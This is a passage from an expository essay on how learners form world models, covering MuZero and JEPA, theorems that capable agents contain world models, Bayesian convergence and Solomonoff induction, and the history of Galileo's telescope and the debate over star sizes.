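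MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games. Unlike the chess and Go programs in Sutton's history, it did not start with the rules, though it could still practise as much as its computers allowed.

Later versions of MuZero handle continuous movements and chance events. The prominent world models of 2025 and 2026 mostly follow a looser form of the principle. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, a JEPA from 2026 that uses SIGReg, do not predict rewards or values, but they too leave out much of what a camera records.

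LeCun states in his slides for *World Models* that a world model should not be a simulator, a "digital twin" of a machine or a system that generates video. His company, AMI Labs, lists industrial process control among its main applications. By LeCun's count, an Airbus A380 has 25,000 sensors. A model could help control such a machine by predicting how its state will respond to a change of settings, without generating images.

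MuZero and a JEPA leave out information for different reasons. A ticking clock on the wall is easy to predict and irrelevant to the cup, so a JEPA might represent it, while training like MuZero's would not require a model to do so. The roll of a die is unpredictable, so a JEPA might ignore it, but if points depend on the roll, a value-equivalent model must at least get the average number of points right. LeCun also asks for more than good choices on one task, defining a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention regardless of the agent's goal.

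### When the task changes

The main objection to judging a model by its past tasks is that two models can agree on all of them and disagree on the next. Suppose someone now sits at the left end of the tray and wants the cup. The robot scores 10 points if the cup arrives there and nothing otherwise. A gentle push actually earns 8 points on average and a hard push 3, but the robot's model predicts 1 and 2. The robot therefore pushes hard and averages 3 points instead of 8. The cup and tray are the same as before, but any amount of practice scored only on the old task could not have exposed the mistake.

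Jinke He and colleagues found a related weakness in MuZero itself. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. Each agent's model predicted rewards accurately over a few steps, but its errors grew as it predicted further ahead, even for moves the agent itself would choose. The errors were also larger for sequences of moves the agent was unlikely to make. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate estimates of how well the agents' later, better policies would perform.

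MuZero works despite this because its policy network steers the search towards familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. When He and colleagues removed that guidance and made the search rely on the learned model alone, planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. The same kind of search worked much better when it used the true rules instead of the model. These are small games, and He and colleagues warn against extending the result to systems with extra training objectives. Still, the result shows that training a model for value equivalence does not necessarily make it value equivalent, even for the policy that collected the data.

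Similar failures occur outside games. The Chinese article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a language model that researchers trained in 2024 on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes between two places but did badly when it had to make detours. Models trained on planetary orbits have likewise predicted the orbits well but failed at new tasks.

Defenders of the predictive view can reply that these models did not predict well enough, and that their builders should demand adequacy over a wider range. In the cup example, one more task is sufficient. A model that gives the right expected points for a gentle push on both tasks must satisfy

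10(p_left + p_right) = 9
10 p_left = 8
p_left + p_right + p_floor = 1

The only solution is 80%, 10% and 10%, the true probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as designers add policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. If the learner cannot represent the true model, no value-equivalent model is left, which is again the problem of misspecification.

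### What a capable agent's choices reveal

An agent may have no explicit model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent that is good at enough long tasks must have such a representation, because anyone who can set it goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves.

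The method resembles the test with the doctor in Richens and Everitt's earlier proof. Suppose the robot must push the cup gently ten times, returning it to the middle after each push. It may aim for the cup to go left either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. If the true chance of going left is 80%, then for k = 7 the better choice is "more than 7", which succeeds 68% of the time. For k = 8 it is "at most 8", which succeeds 62% of the time. An observer who sees the robot switch between 7 and 8 can infer that the chance is close to 80%, without looking inside the robot.

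The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, at least two possible actions and rules that never change. The agent must see the whole state, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the observer's estimate P̂ then satisfies

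|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.06. The limit is about the same for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, if n is about 1,000. So even an agent that usually fails at long tasks must know the probabilities accurately to succeed that often. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need this knowledge, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices can reveal nothing about the probabilities.

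They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the original theorem as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which software agents work.

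The original theorem guarantees a predictive model, but not a unique account of hidden causes. It takes the list of states as given, and the observer recovers only the probabilities of moving between them. Richens and colleagues note that these probabilities generally do not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. If a warning lamp and an alarm always come on together, the robot can predict both perfectly without knowing whether the lamp's circuit triggers the alarm or the reverse. The difference matters once somebody cuts a wire, so an agent that must cope with changes to its environment needs more causal knowledge than one that only receives new goals. The theorem also does not establish whether the agent uses the information to plan.

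A defender of the predictive view can add the cut wire to the list of cases that a model must predict. The remaining dispute is about how many cases the list should include. A chess program can practise on positions from across the whole game, because the rules define which positions can occur. A household robot will meet objects, faults and requests that nobody listed, and its builders cannot check its predictions for all of them. People who insist on a correct theory often want predictions that hold in those cases too.

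## Whether prior assumptions lose their influence as evidence grows

A bent coin is enough to show when evidence outweighs a learner's starting assumptions. Three observers watch someone toss it, and each wants to know its bias, the chance that it lands heads. The first gives every possible bias the same prior probability, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). The second expects few heads and has the prior Beta(10,90). A Beta(a,b) prior works as if the observer had already seen a heads and b tails, so after h heads in n tosses the estimate is

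(a + h)/(a + b + n)

The third observer gives equal probability to every bias up to one half, and zero to anything higher. Suppose that 70% of the tosses come up heads:

| Tosses | Heads | Beta(1,1) | Beta(10,90) | Nothing above one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.499 |
| 100,000 | 70,000 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.500 |

After 100,000 tosses, the first two observers' estimates are both within 0.001 of 0.7. The number of tosses needed depends on the prior. The second observer needs about 5,900 to come within 0.01 of the observed share, while someone with the prior Beta(1000,9000), who has the same initial expectation but holds it more firmly, would need 590,000. The third observer's estimate never comes that close, no matter how many tosses there are.

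### What the convergence theorems require

Joseph Doob proved the first very general theorem of this kind in 1948. If an observer's hypotheses all give different probabilities to the data, then with probability 1 the observer's beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis. But this probability comes from the observer's own prior. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) note that a Bayesian can therefore be sure of converging, while other statisticians will want to know for which truths the method works. Doob's theorem holds even for the third observer, because the biases that would keep him from reaching the truth are the ones he considers impossible.

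In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins compared two observers who see the same data but may start with different probabilities. Suppose the second observer initially gives probability zero to every event that the first does. The second is then certain (in the sense of probability 1) that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink to zero as observations accumulate. Both observers can be certain of this only if they initially give probability zero to exactly the same events.

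That condition covers events in the infinite future as well as finite runs of data. Suppose one observer is certain that a coin's bias is 0.5 and another is certain that it is 0.6. They agree that any finite run of heads and tails could occur, but they disagree completely about the long-run share of heads, so dₙ stays at 1.

Observers can agree about the next toss well before they agree about the long run. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior, who watch a coin with a bias of 0.65. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but dₙ is 0.23 because they still disagree about, for example, whether the long-run share of heads will exceed 0.64. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not strictly cover this simulation, since both observers gave zero probability to a bias of exactly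 0.65, but a different theorem guarantees that they will agree.

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, extended the two theorems about coins and sequences to any hypothesis that can be stated in a language containing arithmetic and a few terms for observable facts. Their result requires any two possible worlds to differ in at least one observation that will eventually be made. The probability of each hypothesis then tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds with prior probability zero. Two observers who are equally dogmatic, meaning roughly that they give zero probability to the same statements, will also come to agree about all hypotheses simultaneously.

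Gaifman and Snir call this an "inner justification" because it does not justify the observer's prior. They also note that estimating how long convergence will take requires further assumptions. Goodman's emeralds show why. Suppose a learner gives "all emeralds are green" a probability of one half and divides the other half among grue hypotheses with different dates. Each date that passes refutes one of them, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the total for the remaining dates must shrink towards zero. The learner will eventually be almost certain that emeralds are green. But if nearly all the grue probability belongs to a date a century away, the learner's confidence will barely change until then.

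A learner also cannot just adopt a prior that rules nothing out. Gaifman and Snir prove that priors which give positive probability to wider classes of hypotheses must be more complex, meaning harder to define. For any prior that can be defined in their mathematical language, there is a less dogmatic but more complex one.

### Hypotheses that the data cannot separate

Consider a radioactive source that emits a particle in any given second with probability e, and a detector that registers each particle with probability d. The detector clicks with probability ed. The pairs (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7) both give 0.35, so the probability of k clicks in n seconds contains the same factor for both:

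0.35ᵏ × 0.65ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This factor cancels when a learner uses Bayes' rule to compare the two pairs. A learner who starts with three-to-one odds in favour of the first pair will still have those odds after a billion clicks.

The prior also keeps its influence when a learner considers every possible pair. Suppose one learner gives all pairs the same prior probability, while another thinks good detectors are more likely and uses a prior proportional to d. With endless data, both learn that ed = 0.35, but the first learner's mean estimate of the emission rate is 0.62 and the second's is 0.57. They make identical predictions about future clicks, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but they never agree about the source. Gaifman and Snir's theorem does not apply, because clicks alone do not separate the hypotheses. Testing the detector with a source of known strength would separate them.

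### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The third observer of the coin ends up at 0.5 because that is the closest he can get to 0.7. Statisticians measure closeness here by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution P and a hypothesis Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

This divergence is the average amount, per observation, by which the log probability of the data under the truth exceeds that under the hypothesis. For a coin with a true bias of 0.7, the divergence is 0.082 for a hypothesis of 0.5 and 0.184 for one of 0.4. Each toss therefore raises the odds of 0.5 against 0.4 by a factor of about 1.11 on average, and after a thousand tosses an observer choosing between the two is almost certain of 0.5, even though it is false. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which the same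 thing happens with far larger sets of hypotheses.

There may also be more than one nearest hypothesis. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a learner's beliefs end up within a set of hypotheses, but need not settle down within it. For example, suppose that a coin is fair and a learner considers only biases of 0.4 and 0.6, with equal prior probability. After n tosses the odds in favour of 0.6 are

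1.5^(heads − tails)

A lead of about 100 for heads or tails is normal after 10,000 tosses, and it gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. In an endless series of fair tosses the lead changes sides infinitely often, so the learner will keep switching between two false hypotheses, becoming nearly certain of each in turn.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures a hypothesis's error only on the kind of data the learner receives. A world model trained on scenes in which nothing breaks may settle on the hypothesis that best predicts those scenes, even if another hypothesis it can represent would better predict what happens when things break.

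### A die with infinitely many faces

In simple cases, such as coins and ordinary dice, a learner can avoid these failures by spreading its prior over every possibility. Diaconis and Freedman explain that with finitely many outcomes and independent trials, a Bayesian learner converges to the truth as long as its prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small.

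That condition is no longer sufficient when there are infinitely many outcomes. In 1963 David Freedman constructed a prior for a die with infinitely many faces that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth but leads the learner to become certain of a different distribution. Such a neighbourhood limits a hypothesis's error on only finitely many faces, so hypotheses inside it can still be badly wrong about all the others. Putting probability near the truth therefore does not ensure that any of it belongs to hypotheses that predict well.

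Bayesians replied that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman answered with a more ordinary problem, in which someone measures an unknown quantity many times, with random errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative. They used a kind of prior that practising statisticians had recommended. If the distribution of errors has three humps of a certain shape, the Bayesian estimate settles near a wrong value above or below the truth, even though the average of the measurements would have converged to the right answer.

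They also describe priors that do work for every possible truth about the infinite die. One treats the total probability as a stick, breaking off a random fraction for the first face, then a random fraction of the remainder for the second, and so on. Any other prior can be closely approximated by one from this family, so a designer can avoid the failures, but only if they know about them.

A similar difficulty can arise for world models. A digital camera can produce only finitely many different frames, but a world model must learn how each frame depends on earlier ones. If that dependence can reach back without limit, the model's hypotheses have infinitely many unknown quantities, and the guarantee for ordinary dice no longer applies.

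### Belot's complaint

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Gordon Belot (2013) objects to the certainty that these theorems impose. He considers a learner that sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. The sequence might record, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet. Any finite stretch is compatible with both answers, so Belot is interested in open-minded learners, which could always change their answer if they saw the right further data.

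For every such learner, some sequence of data keeps it from ever settling on whether the sequence is periodic. The sequence starts with a repeating pattern, which continues until the learner gives "periodic" a probability above one half. The data then break the pattern until that probability falls below one half. Next, they follow a periodic sequence that begins with everything shown so far, until the probability rises above one half again. These steps repeat forever. Belot proves that such sequences are typical, in a sense mathematicians use to compare the sizes of infinite sets, yet the learner's own prior gives them a total probability of zero.

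Belot grants that methods other than Bayes' rule also fail on this problem. But he objects that Bayesians have to be certain they will succeed, even when they can see how hard the problem is.

Belot considers two replies. A Bayesian could dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that life is a dream. Belot answers that they are ordinary possibilities, because the data would eventually refute every false hypothesis about which sequence is being shown. A Bayesian could instead forbid open-minded priors, but someone who thinks that Hyperion's motion may be chaotic has good reason not to let any finite record decide the question.

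A better reply is that "typical" in Belot's sense does not mean "likely". If you toss a fair coin forever, the share of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, yet the sequences in which this happens are atypical in Belot's sense. This undermines any suggestion that the learner should expect to fail, but it does not explain why the learner must give failure zero probability.

Other philosophers have answered that part of the complaint by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities. Without this rule, a Bayesian is allowed to doubt that she will converge, but she may in fact fail to converge. In the emerald example, the probability left for later grue dates had to shrink only because of countable additivity. Without it, some of that probability could remain no matter how much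 evidence she gathered.

### Solomonoff induction

The most ambitious attempt to leave nothing out is Solomonoff induction, the ideal that Yudkowsky had in mind in *That Alien Message*. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that calculate probabilities for sequences of bits. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ(p), so each extra bit halves its weight. The predictor M averages the probabilities Pₚ that the programs give to a string x:

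M(x) = Σₚ 2^−ℓ(p) Pₚ(x)

M predicts the next bit by comparing the two possible continuations of the string. This is equivalent to updating the programs' weights by Bayes' rule and combining all their predictions according to those weights.

Suppose that the data come from a process μ, and that the shortest program for μ is K bits long. That program is one of the terms in the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^−K μ(x). On average, ln[μ(x)/M(x)] can therefore never exceed K ln 2, however long the string. This quantity is a sum of contributions from the individual bits, and each contribution is on average at least twice the squared difference between M's prediction and the true probability. Hence

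Expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2/2) K

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls this result celebrated. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 347, even over an infinite sequence. On average, at most about 34,700 predictions can be off by 0.1 or more.

The bound depends on the reference machine, the computer whose language the programs are written in. Changing the machine can increase K by a constant c, the length of a translation program, as explained in the discussion of "grue". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the method succeeds in the long run even with terrible choices of machine. But if c is a million bits, the bound allows another 347,000 units of error. Each prediction can contribute at most one unit, so the bound guarantees nothing about at least the first 347,000 predictions.

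The bound limits only the total error. Even if the bound is small compared with the number of bits in a video, the errors may be in the few bits that show whether a cup slipped.

Goodman's problem also remains in a weaker form. The sum includes programs that print ones until some distant step and zeros afterwards, and such a program has a fairly high weight if that step has a short description, such as 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The probability M assigns to a sequence of ones continuing therefore approaches 1 more slowly than any rate a computer could calculate.

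Good prediction by this method does not imply a unique theory, because data cannot change the relative weights in M of programs that make the same predictions. If a 1,000-bit program and a 1,010-bit program give every string the same probability, the shorter one starts with 1,024 times the weight of the longer one and keeps that advantage. This could be true of programs with different laws of attraction that both print the circular orbit. The ratio depends only on the programs' lengths, and another reference machine might reverse which one is shorter.

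No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes it as computable only in the limit, meaning that a computer can keep improving its approximation by running more programs for longer, but nobody can calculate in general how close the approximation is. No computable predictor can match the guarantee, because a program can run any such predictor and always output the bit it rates less likely. This produces a computable sequence on which the predictor does badly at every step. The proof doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction itself because no program can run it exactly.

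### How far trained networks resemble these learners

A network can learn to approximate Bayesian prediction without anyone programming it to use Bayes' rule. For example, a network could be trained on millions of sequences of coin tosses, each from a different coin, with biases drawn from Beta(10,90). The second observer would have the lowest possible loss on such sequences, and would estimate the bias at 0.645 after seeing 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. Training on more sequences from the same source would bring the network closer to that estimate, not to the observed frequency of 0.7. Such a network gets its prior from its training data, and only the sequence it is currently reading acts as evidence against that prior.

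Experiments have found this behaviour in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes work by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers on artificial statistical problems and compared their answers with those of slow, accurate Bayesian methods. The transformers often matched the Bayesian answers, and often stayed close to them when the test data differed from the training data. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), however, cites a 2024 study in which transformers followed Bayesian predictions for the families of functions they had trained on but departed from them for other families.

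These tests are possible because the researchers invented the problems and could calculate the right answers. Nobody can calculate them for ordinary text, and *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that without them, researchers cannot distinguish a model that performs Bayesian calculations from one that has learned useful shortcuts. The evidence that large language models or video models reason like ideal Bayesians is therefore much weaker than the evidence for small networks on artificial tasks.

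Even a network that is close to the ideal predictor on average can be far from it in rare environments. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a network whose average loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the minimum. Its extra squared error, averaged over the environments in its training data, is at most of order η. But in an environment that makes up a fraction w of the training data, the extra error can be of order η/w. For Solomonoff's prior this becomes η × 2^K, which grows exponentially with K, the length of the environment's shortest program.

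Their proof constructs a network that fails in this way. Suppose only one training sequence in a million begins with a certain string. The network predicts perfectly except after that string, when it guesses at random for the next 10,000 bits. This adds at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits to its average loss, which its builders would hardly notice. But in an environment where every sequence begins with that string, all 10,000 predictions are random guesses. An ideal Bayesian predictor would adapt to such an environment with a total squared error of around 10.

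More training data reduce this risk if they contain more of the rare environment. If one training sequence in 10,000 began with the string, the same loss of 0.01 bits would allow only 100 random guesses. Li and Teng consider this a reason to add artificial examples of important but uncommon tasks. A designer who does so must first decide which uncommon tasks are important.

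## What the telescope settled and what it did not

Before 1609, astronomers observed the sky with the naked eye. By January 1610 Galileo had a telescope that magnified 21 times, and in March he published *Sidereus Nuncius* (*The Starry Messenger*), in which he reported mountains on the Moon, previously unseen stars and four moons circling Jupiter. Over the next 60 years, the richer data from telescopes helped astronomers reject Ptolemy's theory of the planets and work out the shape of Saturn. But the data could not show whether Copernicus or Tycho Brahe was right, and it made a false argument against Copernicus look stronger.

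### Whether to trust the telescope

On 24 and 25 April 1610, Galileo showed his telescope to 24 professors at the house of the astronomer Giovanni Antonio Magini in Bologna. Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method* (1975) quotes what two of the people there told Kepler. Magini's assistant, Martin Horky, had tested the instrument day and night. "Below it works wonderfully; in the heavens it deceives one," he wrote, because some stars appeared double. Magini reported that more than twenty learned men had looked and none had seen Jupiter's newly discovered moons distinctly. Horky later published a pamphlet against Galileo. According to Museo Galileo's *Martin Horky*, Magini then threw Horky out of the house and Kepler ended his friendship with him.

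Some people refused to look through the telescope at all, including Cremonini, the highest-paid academic in Italy and a good friend of Galileo's (History Today, *Galileo's Telescopes*). Kepler publicly endorsed the discoveries within weeks, although his own telescopes were too weak to show Jupiter's moons. History Today attributes this to his belief in Copernicus's system, which hardly anyone else shared. But so many Italians wrote to Prague saying they had seen nothing that by August even Kepler was asking for witnesses. Galileo replied that many people in five cities had seen the moons, but that "all are silent on the subject and undecided" (translated in Famous Trials, *August 19, 1610*).

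Feyerabend argued that Galileo had no good reason at the time to trust what the telescope showed in the heavens. It worked well on the ground. At a demonstration in Rome in April 1611, guests on the Janiculum hill counted the windows of a palace sixteen Italian miles away and read an inscription at least two miles off, including the full stops between the letters. But people could tell which parts of such images came from the lenses because they knew what windows and letters looked like from close up, and nobody had seen Jupiter from close up. Many scholars also believed that heavenly bodies were made of different materials from earthly ones and obeyed different laws, so a test on a palace did not show what the telescope would do with light from a planet.

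The telescope's pictures of the sky were also hard to reconcile with each other. Galileo reported that a telescope that magnified other objects a hundred times made a star look only four or five times larger. Through the telescope, the Moon looked mountainous except along its outer edge, which looked perfectly smooth. One of his drawings shows a round crater so big that it should be visible to the naked eye, but it isn't. Feyerabend thought that only a theory of telescopic vision could have separated the real features from the false ones. The available theory, Kepler's, made a plainly false prediction about how far away things look through a magnifying glass.

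Feyerabend thought Galileo trusted the telescope because its images agreed with Copernicus's theory. If Venus circles the Sun, its farthest distance from the Earth is about six times its nearest, so its disk should cover nearly forty times as much of the sky when it is nearest. This change is hardly visible to the naked eye, but it is visible through a telescope. Feyerabend concluded that Galileo had used two doubtful ideas, Copernicus's theory and the reliability of the telescope, to support each other.

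Better evidence came when other people soon built their own telescopes, because a bubble in one lens would not turn up in lenses ground separately in other countries. Mario Biagioli, in *Replication or Monopoly?*, lists the observers who saw Jupiter's moons in 1610 without Galileo's help. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular training in optics or astronomy, saw them in May. Thomas Harriot saw them in England in October, and Nicolas Peiresc and Joseph Gaultier saw them in France in November. The Jesuit astronomers in Rome were still unsure in late November whether the spots were planets, but confirmed on 17 December that they were.

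The spots also moved in a way that no flaw in the glass could explain. On 20 September Santini saw all four on the same side of Jupiter, and three days later he saw three on one side and one on the other. By July Galileo had sent Kepler tables of the moons' positions. But astronomers accepted the moons long before they could predict their positions well. Van Helden (1970), in *The Study of Saturn's Rings 1610-1675*, notes that the first reliable published tables date from 1668.

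Galileo also had a way to calibrate his telescope. He told readers to fix two circles to a wall, one 20 times as wide as the other, and to look at the small one through the telescope while looking at the large one with the other eye. If they appeared equal, the telescope magnified 20 times. Most historians think he improved the telescope by trial and error. Zik and Hon (2013) disagree in *Galileo's knowledge of optics and the functioning of the telescope*, based on his surviving instruments and a description of an earlier one. They calculate that the telescope he showed in Venice in August 1609 had an eyepiece more than twice as strong as any spectacle lens, which suggests that he knew both lenses contribute to the magnification. He also covered all but 16 millimetres of the 37-millimetre-wide main lens in his 21-power telescope, and optical analysis shows that this removed much of the blur.

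Zik and Hon infer that Galileo had a theory of the telescope and kept it secret. The instruments alone cannot prove this, since a patient craftsman might have arrived at the same design. Whether or not Galileo had a theory, the wall test answers part of Feyerabend's objection, because it measures magnification without relying on any theory of lenses. The test did not show what a telescope does with a single point of light, which later proved important for observing stars.

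Biagioli attributes the delay in confirming Jupiter's moons largely to Galileo's secrecy, not to the difficulty of seeing through a telescope. He argues that Galileo expected it to be easy and feared that rivals would make the next discoveries. *Sidereus Nuncius* therefore left out the size of the lenses and the type of glass. Galileo sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who would not compete with him, but not to Kepler, who finally saw the moons through one that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. Horky had to take a cast of Galileo's lens in secret. Jupiter was also too close to the Sun to observe for two months that summer. Most astronomers still accepted the moons within nine months of publication, which would be hard to explain if seeing them had required special training or a belief in Copernicus. Biagioli has the stronger case on the moons, because the same observations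 brought Kepler and the Jesuits to agree even though they started with very different expectations.

### The phases of Venus

In Ptolemy's system, Venus moves on a small circle whose centre always lies on the line between the Earth and the Sun. If the whole circle is nearer to us than the Sun, the lit side of Venus always faces mostly away from us and we should never see more than half of the disk lit, while if the circle is beyond the Sun, we should always see more than half lit. In late 1610 Galileo watched Venus change from a small round disk to a half disk and then to a much larger crescent. Only a planet that passes both behind the Sun and in front of it can look like this. Anyone who held that the Earth does not move therefore had to accept that Venus circles the Sun.

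The phases also explain why Venus changes so little to the naked eye. When Venus is close enough to look four times as wide as it does at its farthest, only about a quarter of its disk is lit, so the lit area is 4² × ¼ = 4 times as large, far less than forty. The telescope thus explained the naked-eye observations that seemed to contradict it, which was a better reason to trust it than its agreement with Copernicus.

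But the phases could not decide between Copernicus and Tycho, whose Venus also circles the Sun. Let e be the Earth's position and v the position of Venus, both measured from the Sun. The two systems place the three bodies as follows:

Copernicus: Sun at 0, Earth at e, Venus at v
Tycho: Sun at −e, Earth at 0, Venus at v − e

Subtracting e from each of Copernicus's positions gives Tycho's. The distances and angles between the three bodies, and therefore the phases, are the same in both systems at every moment. The same is true of the other planets, so observing planets alone could not have distinguished the two systems, however powerful the telescope. Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632 nevertheless presents a choice between the system of the ancients and that of Copernicus. Schuster (2020) objects that Galileo was pretending Tycho's system was unimportant.

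The two systems do make different predictions about the stars. If the Earth moves, a nearby star should appear to shift back and forth each year against more distant ones, an effect called parallax that should be absent if the Earth stands still. No one in the seventeenth century managed to detect parallax.

### The sizes of the stars

Copernicus explained the missing parallax by putting the stars extremely far away. Tycho, who worked before the telescope, answered with an argument about their size. To the naked eye, the star Altair looks about as wide as Saturn. If it lies just beyond Saturn, as Tycho believed, it is about Saturn's size. But if it is so far away that the Earth's motion around the Sun doesn't visibly shift its position, then it, like every other visible star, must be far larger than the Sun to look as wide as it does.

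Telescopes showed that stars look much smaller than Tycho had thought, which should have weakened this argument, but small telescopes still showed the brighter stars as round disks. The German astronomer Simon Marius reported this in 1614 and concluded that the stars could not be as distant as Copernicus's theory required, and that Tycho was therefore right. Christopher Graney, in *The Telescope Speaks for Tycho*, considers Marius a skilled observer. Marius observed Jupiter's moons more precisely than Galileo did and left a remarkably good description of the Andromeda galaxy.

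In the same year Johann Georg Locher, of Ingolstadt, showed that the argument works for disks of any measurable size. Let α be a star's apparent width, and p its parallax, here meaning the angle that the distance between the Earth and the Sun would cover if someone saw it from the star. Both angles shrink in the same proportion as the star gets farther away, so the distance cancels out:

width of star / distance from Earth to Sun = α / p

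Suppose a star's disk looks 5 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) and astronomers would have noticed a parallax of 10 arcseconds or more. The star must then be wider than 5/10, or half, of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. About 107 Suns side by side would span the full distance, so the star is at least about 54 Suns across. If better measurements lowered the limit on parallax to 1 arcsecond and the disk still looked 5 arcseconds wide, the star would have to be more than 500 Suns across.

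The Italian Jesuit Giovanni Battista Riccioli supported the argument with the best data of his time. In his *New Almagest* of 1651 he explained how he had measured the disks, so that others could repeat his work, and tabulated how large the stars would be under each system. Their sizes were reasonable under Tycho's system but enormous under Copernicus's. At the greatest distances any Copernican had proposed, one star could be bigger than Tycho's entire universe. In 1674 the English scientist Robert Hooke still called this "a grand objection", according to Aleteia's *A new look at the Galileo case from the Vatican Observatory* (2025).

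In fact the telescopes themselves were creating the disks. When light from a single point passes through a round opening it spreads out slightly, an effect called diffraction, and forms a small bright patch. Graney (2008), in *Objects in Telescope Are Farther Than They Appear*, gives the standard formula for the patch's radius, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D the width of the opening:

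θ = 1.22 λ/D

For green light of 550 nanometres and an opening of 2 centimetres, this angle is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ radians, or about 7 arcseconds. The visible disk is smaller because the patch fades towards its edge and the eye misses the faintest part. More of the patch is visible when the star is bright, so bright stars look wider than faint ones. This made the mistake more convincing, since real disks would behave the same way if bright stars were nearer.

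Galileo's habit of covering the outer part of his lens made the problem worse. By the formula, reducing the opening from 37 to 16 millimetres increases θ from 3.7 to 8.7 arcseconds. The smaller opening sharpened his view of the Moon and planets, but it could therefore make stars look wider.

Galileo also took the disks to be real. The clergyman Francesco Ingoli had raised the size objection in a written debate with him, as Church Life Journal's *Science Against Copernicus in the Age of Galileo* recounts. Galileo replied in 1624 that no star looked even 5 arcseconds wide and that the stars could be suns like ours, hundreds of times farther away. But at such distances their parallax would have been easy to see, and his private notes contained evidence that something was wrong.

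In 1617 he had measured Mizar, a pair of stars in the Great Bear. He gave their disks widths of 6 and 4 arcseconds and their separation as 15. The Sun looks 300 times as wide as the larger disk, so he placed that star 300 times as far away as the Sun. By the same method, the smaller star would be 450 times as far away. Graney and Sipes (2009), in *Regarding the Potential Impact of Double Star Observations*, work out what should happen if the Earth moves. There are 206,265 arcseconds in a radian, so the parallaxes are

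206,265/300 ≈ 688 arcseconds
206,265/450 ≈ 458 arcseconds

The difference is 230 arcseconds, more than a hundred times the smallest shift Galileo could measure. The two stars should shift visibly relative to each other every year, but they don't.

In the *Dialogue*, Galileo recommended looking for this kind of pair to test whether the Earth moves, but did not mention that he had found one. Graney and Sipes believe he had already done the test and got a negative result. But they know of only one precise set of measurements, so it is uncertain how carefully he looked for the swing.

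Several explanations would have fitted a pair that did not swing. The Earth might be motionless. The stars might be a hundred times farther away than Galileo had calculated, but they would then be a hundred times wider than the Sun. Or stars might come in different sizes, so that a large one and a small one could lie side by side at the same distance. Mizar's stars are companions, but Galileo could not have learned this from his measurements. He also had no reason, from those measurements, to doubt the assumption behind all these explanations, that the disks were the stars themselves.

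### What exposed the false disks

Correcting the mistake took a different kind of observation, not more measurements of the disks, because every good observer with a small telescope saw them. In 1637 the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades, a star cluster. The Moon moves about half an arcsecond per second, so a star 5 arcseconds wide should have taken about ten seconds to disappear, but the stars vanished at once. Graney traces the earliest suspicions about the disks to Horrocks.

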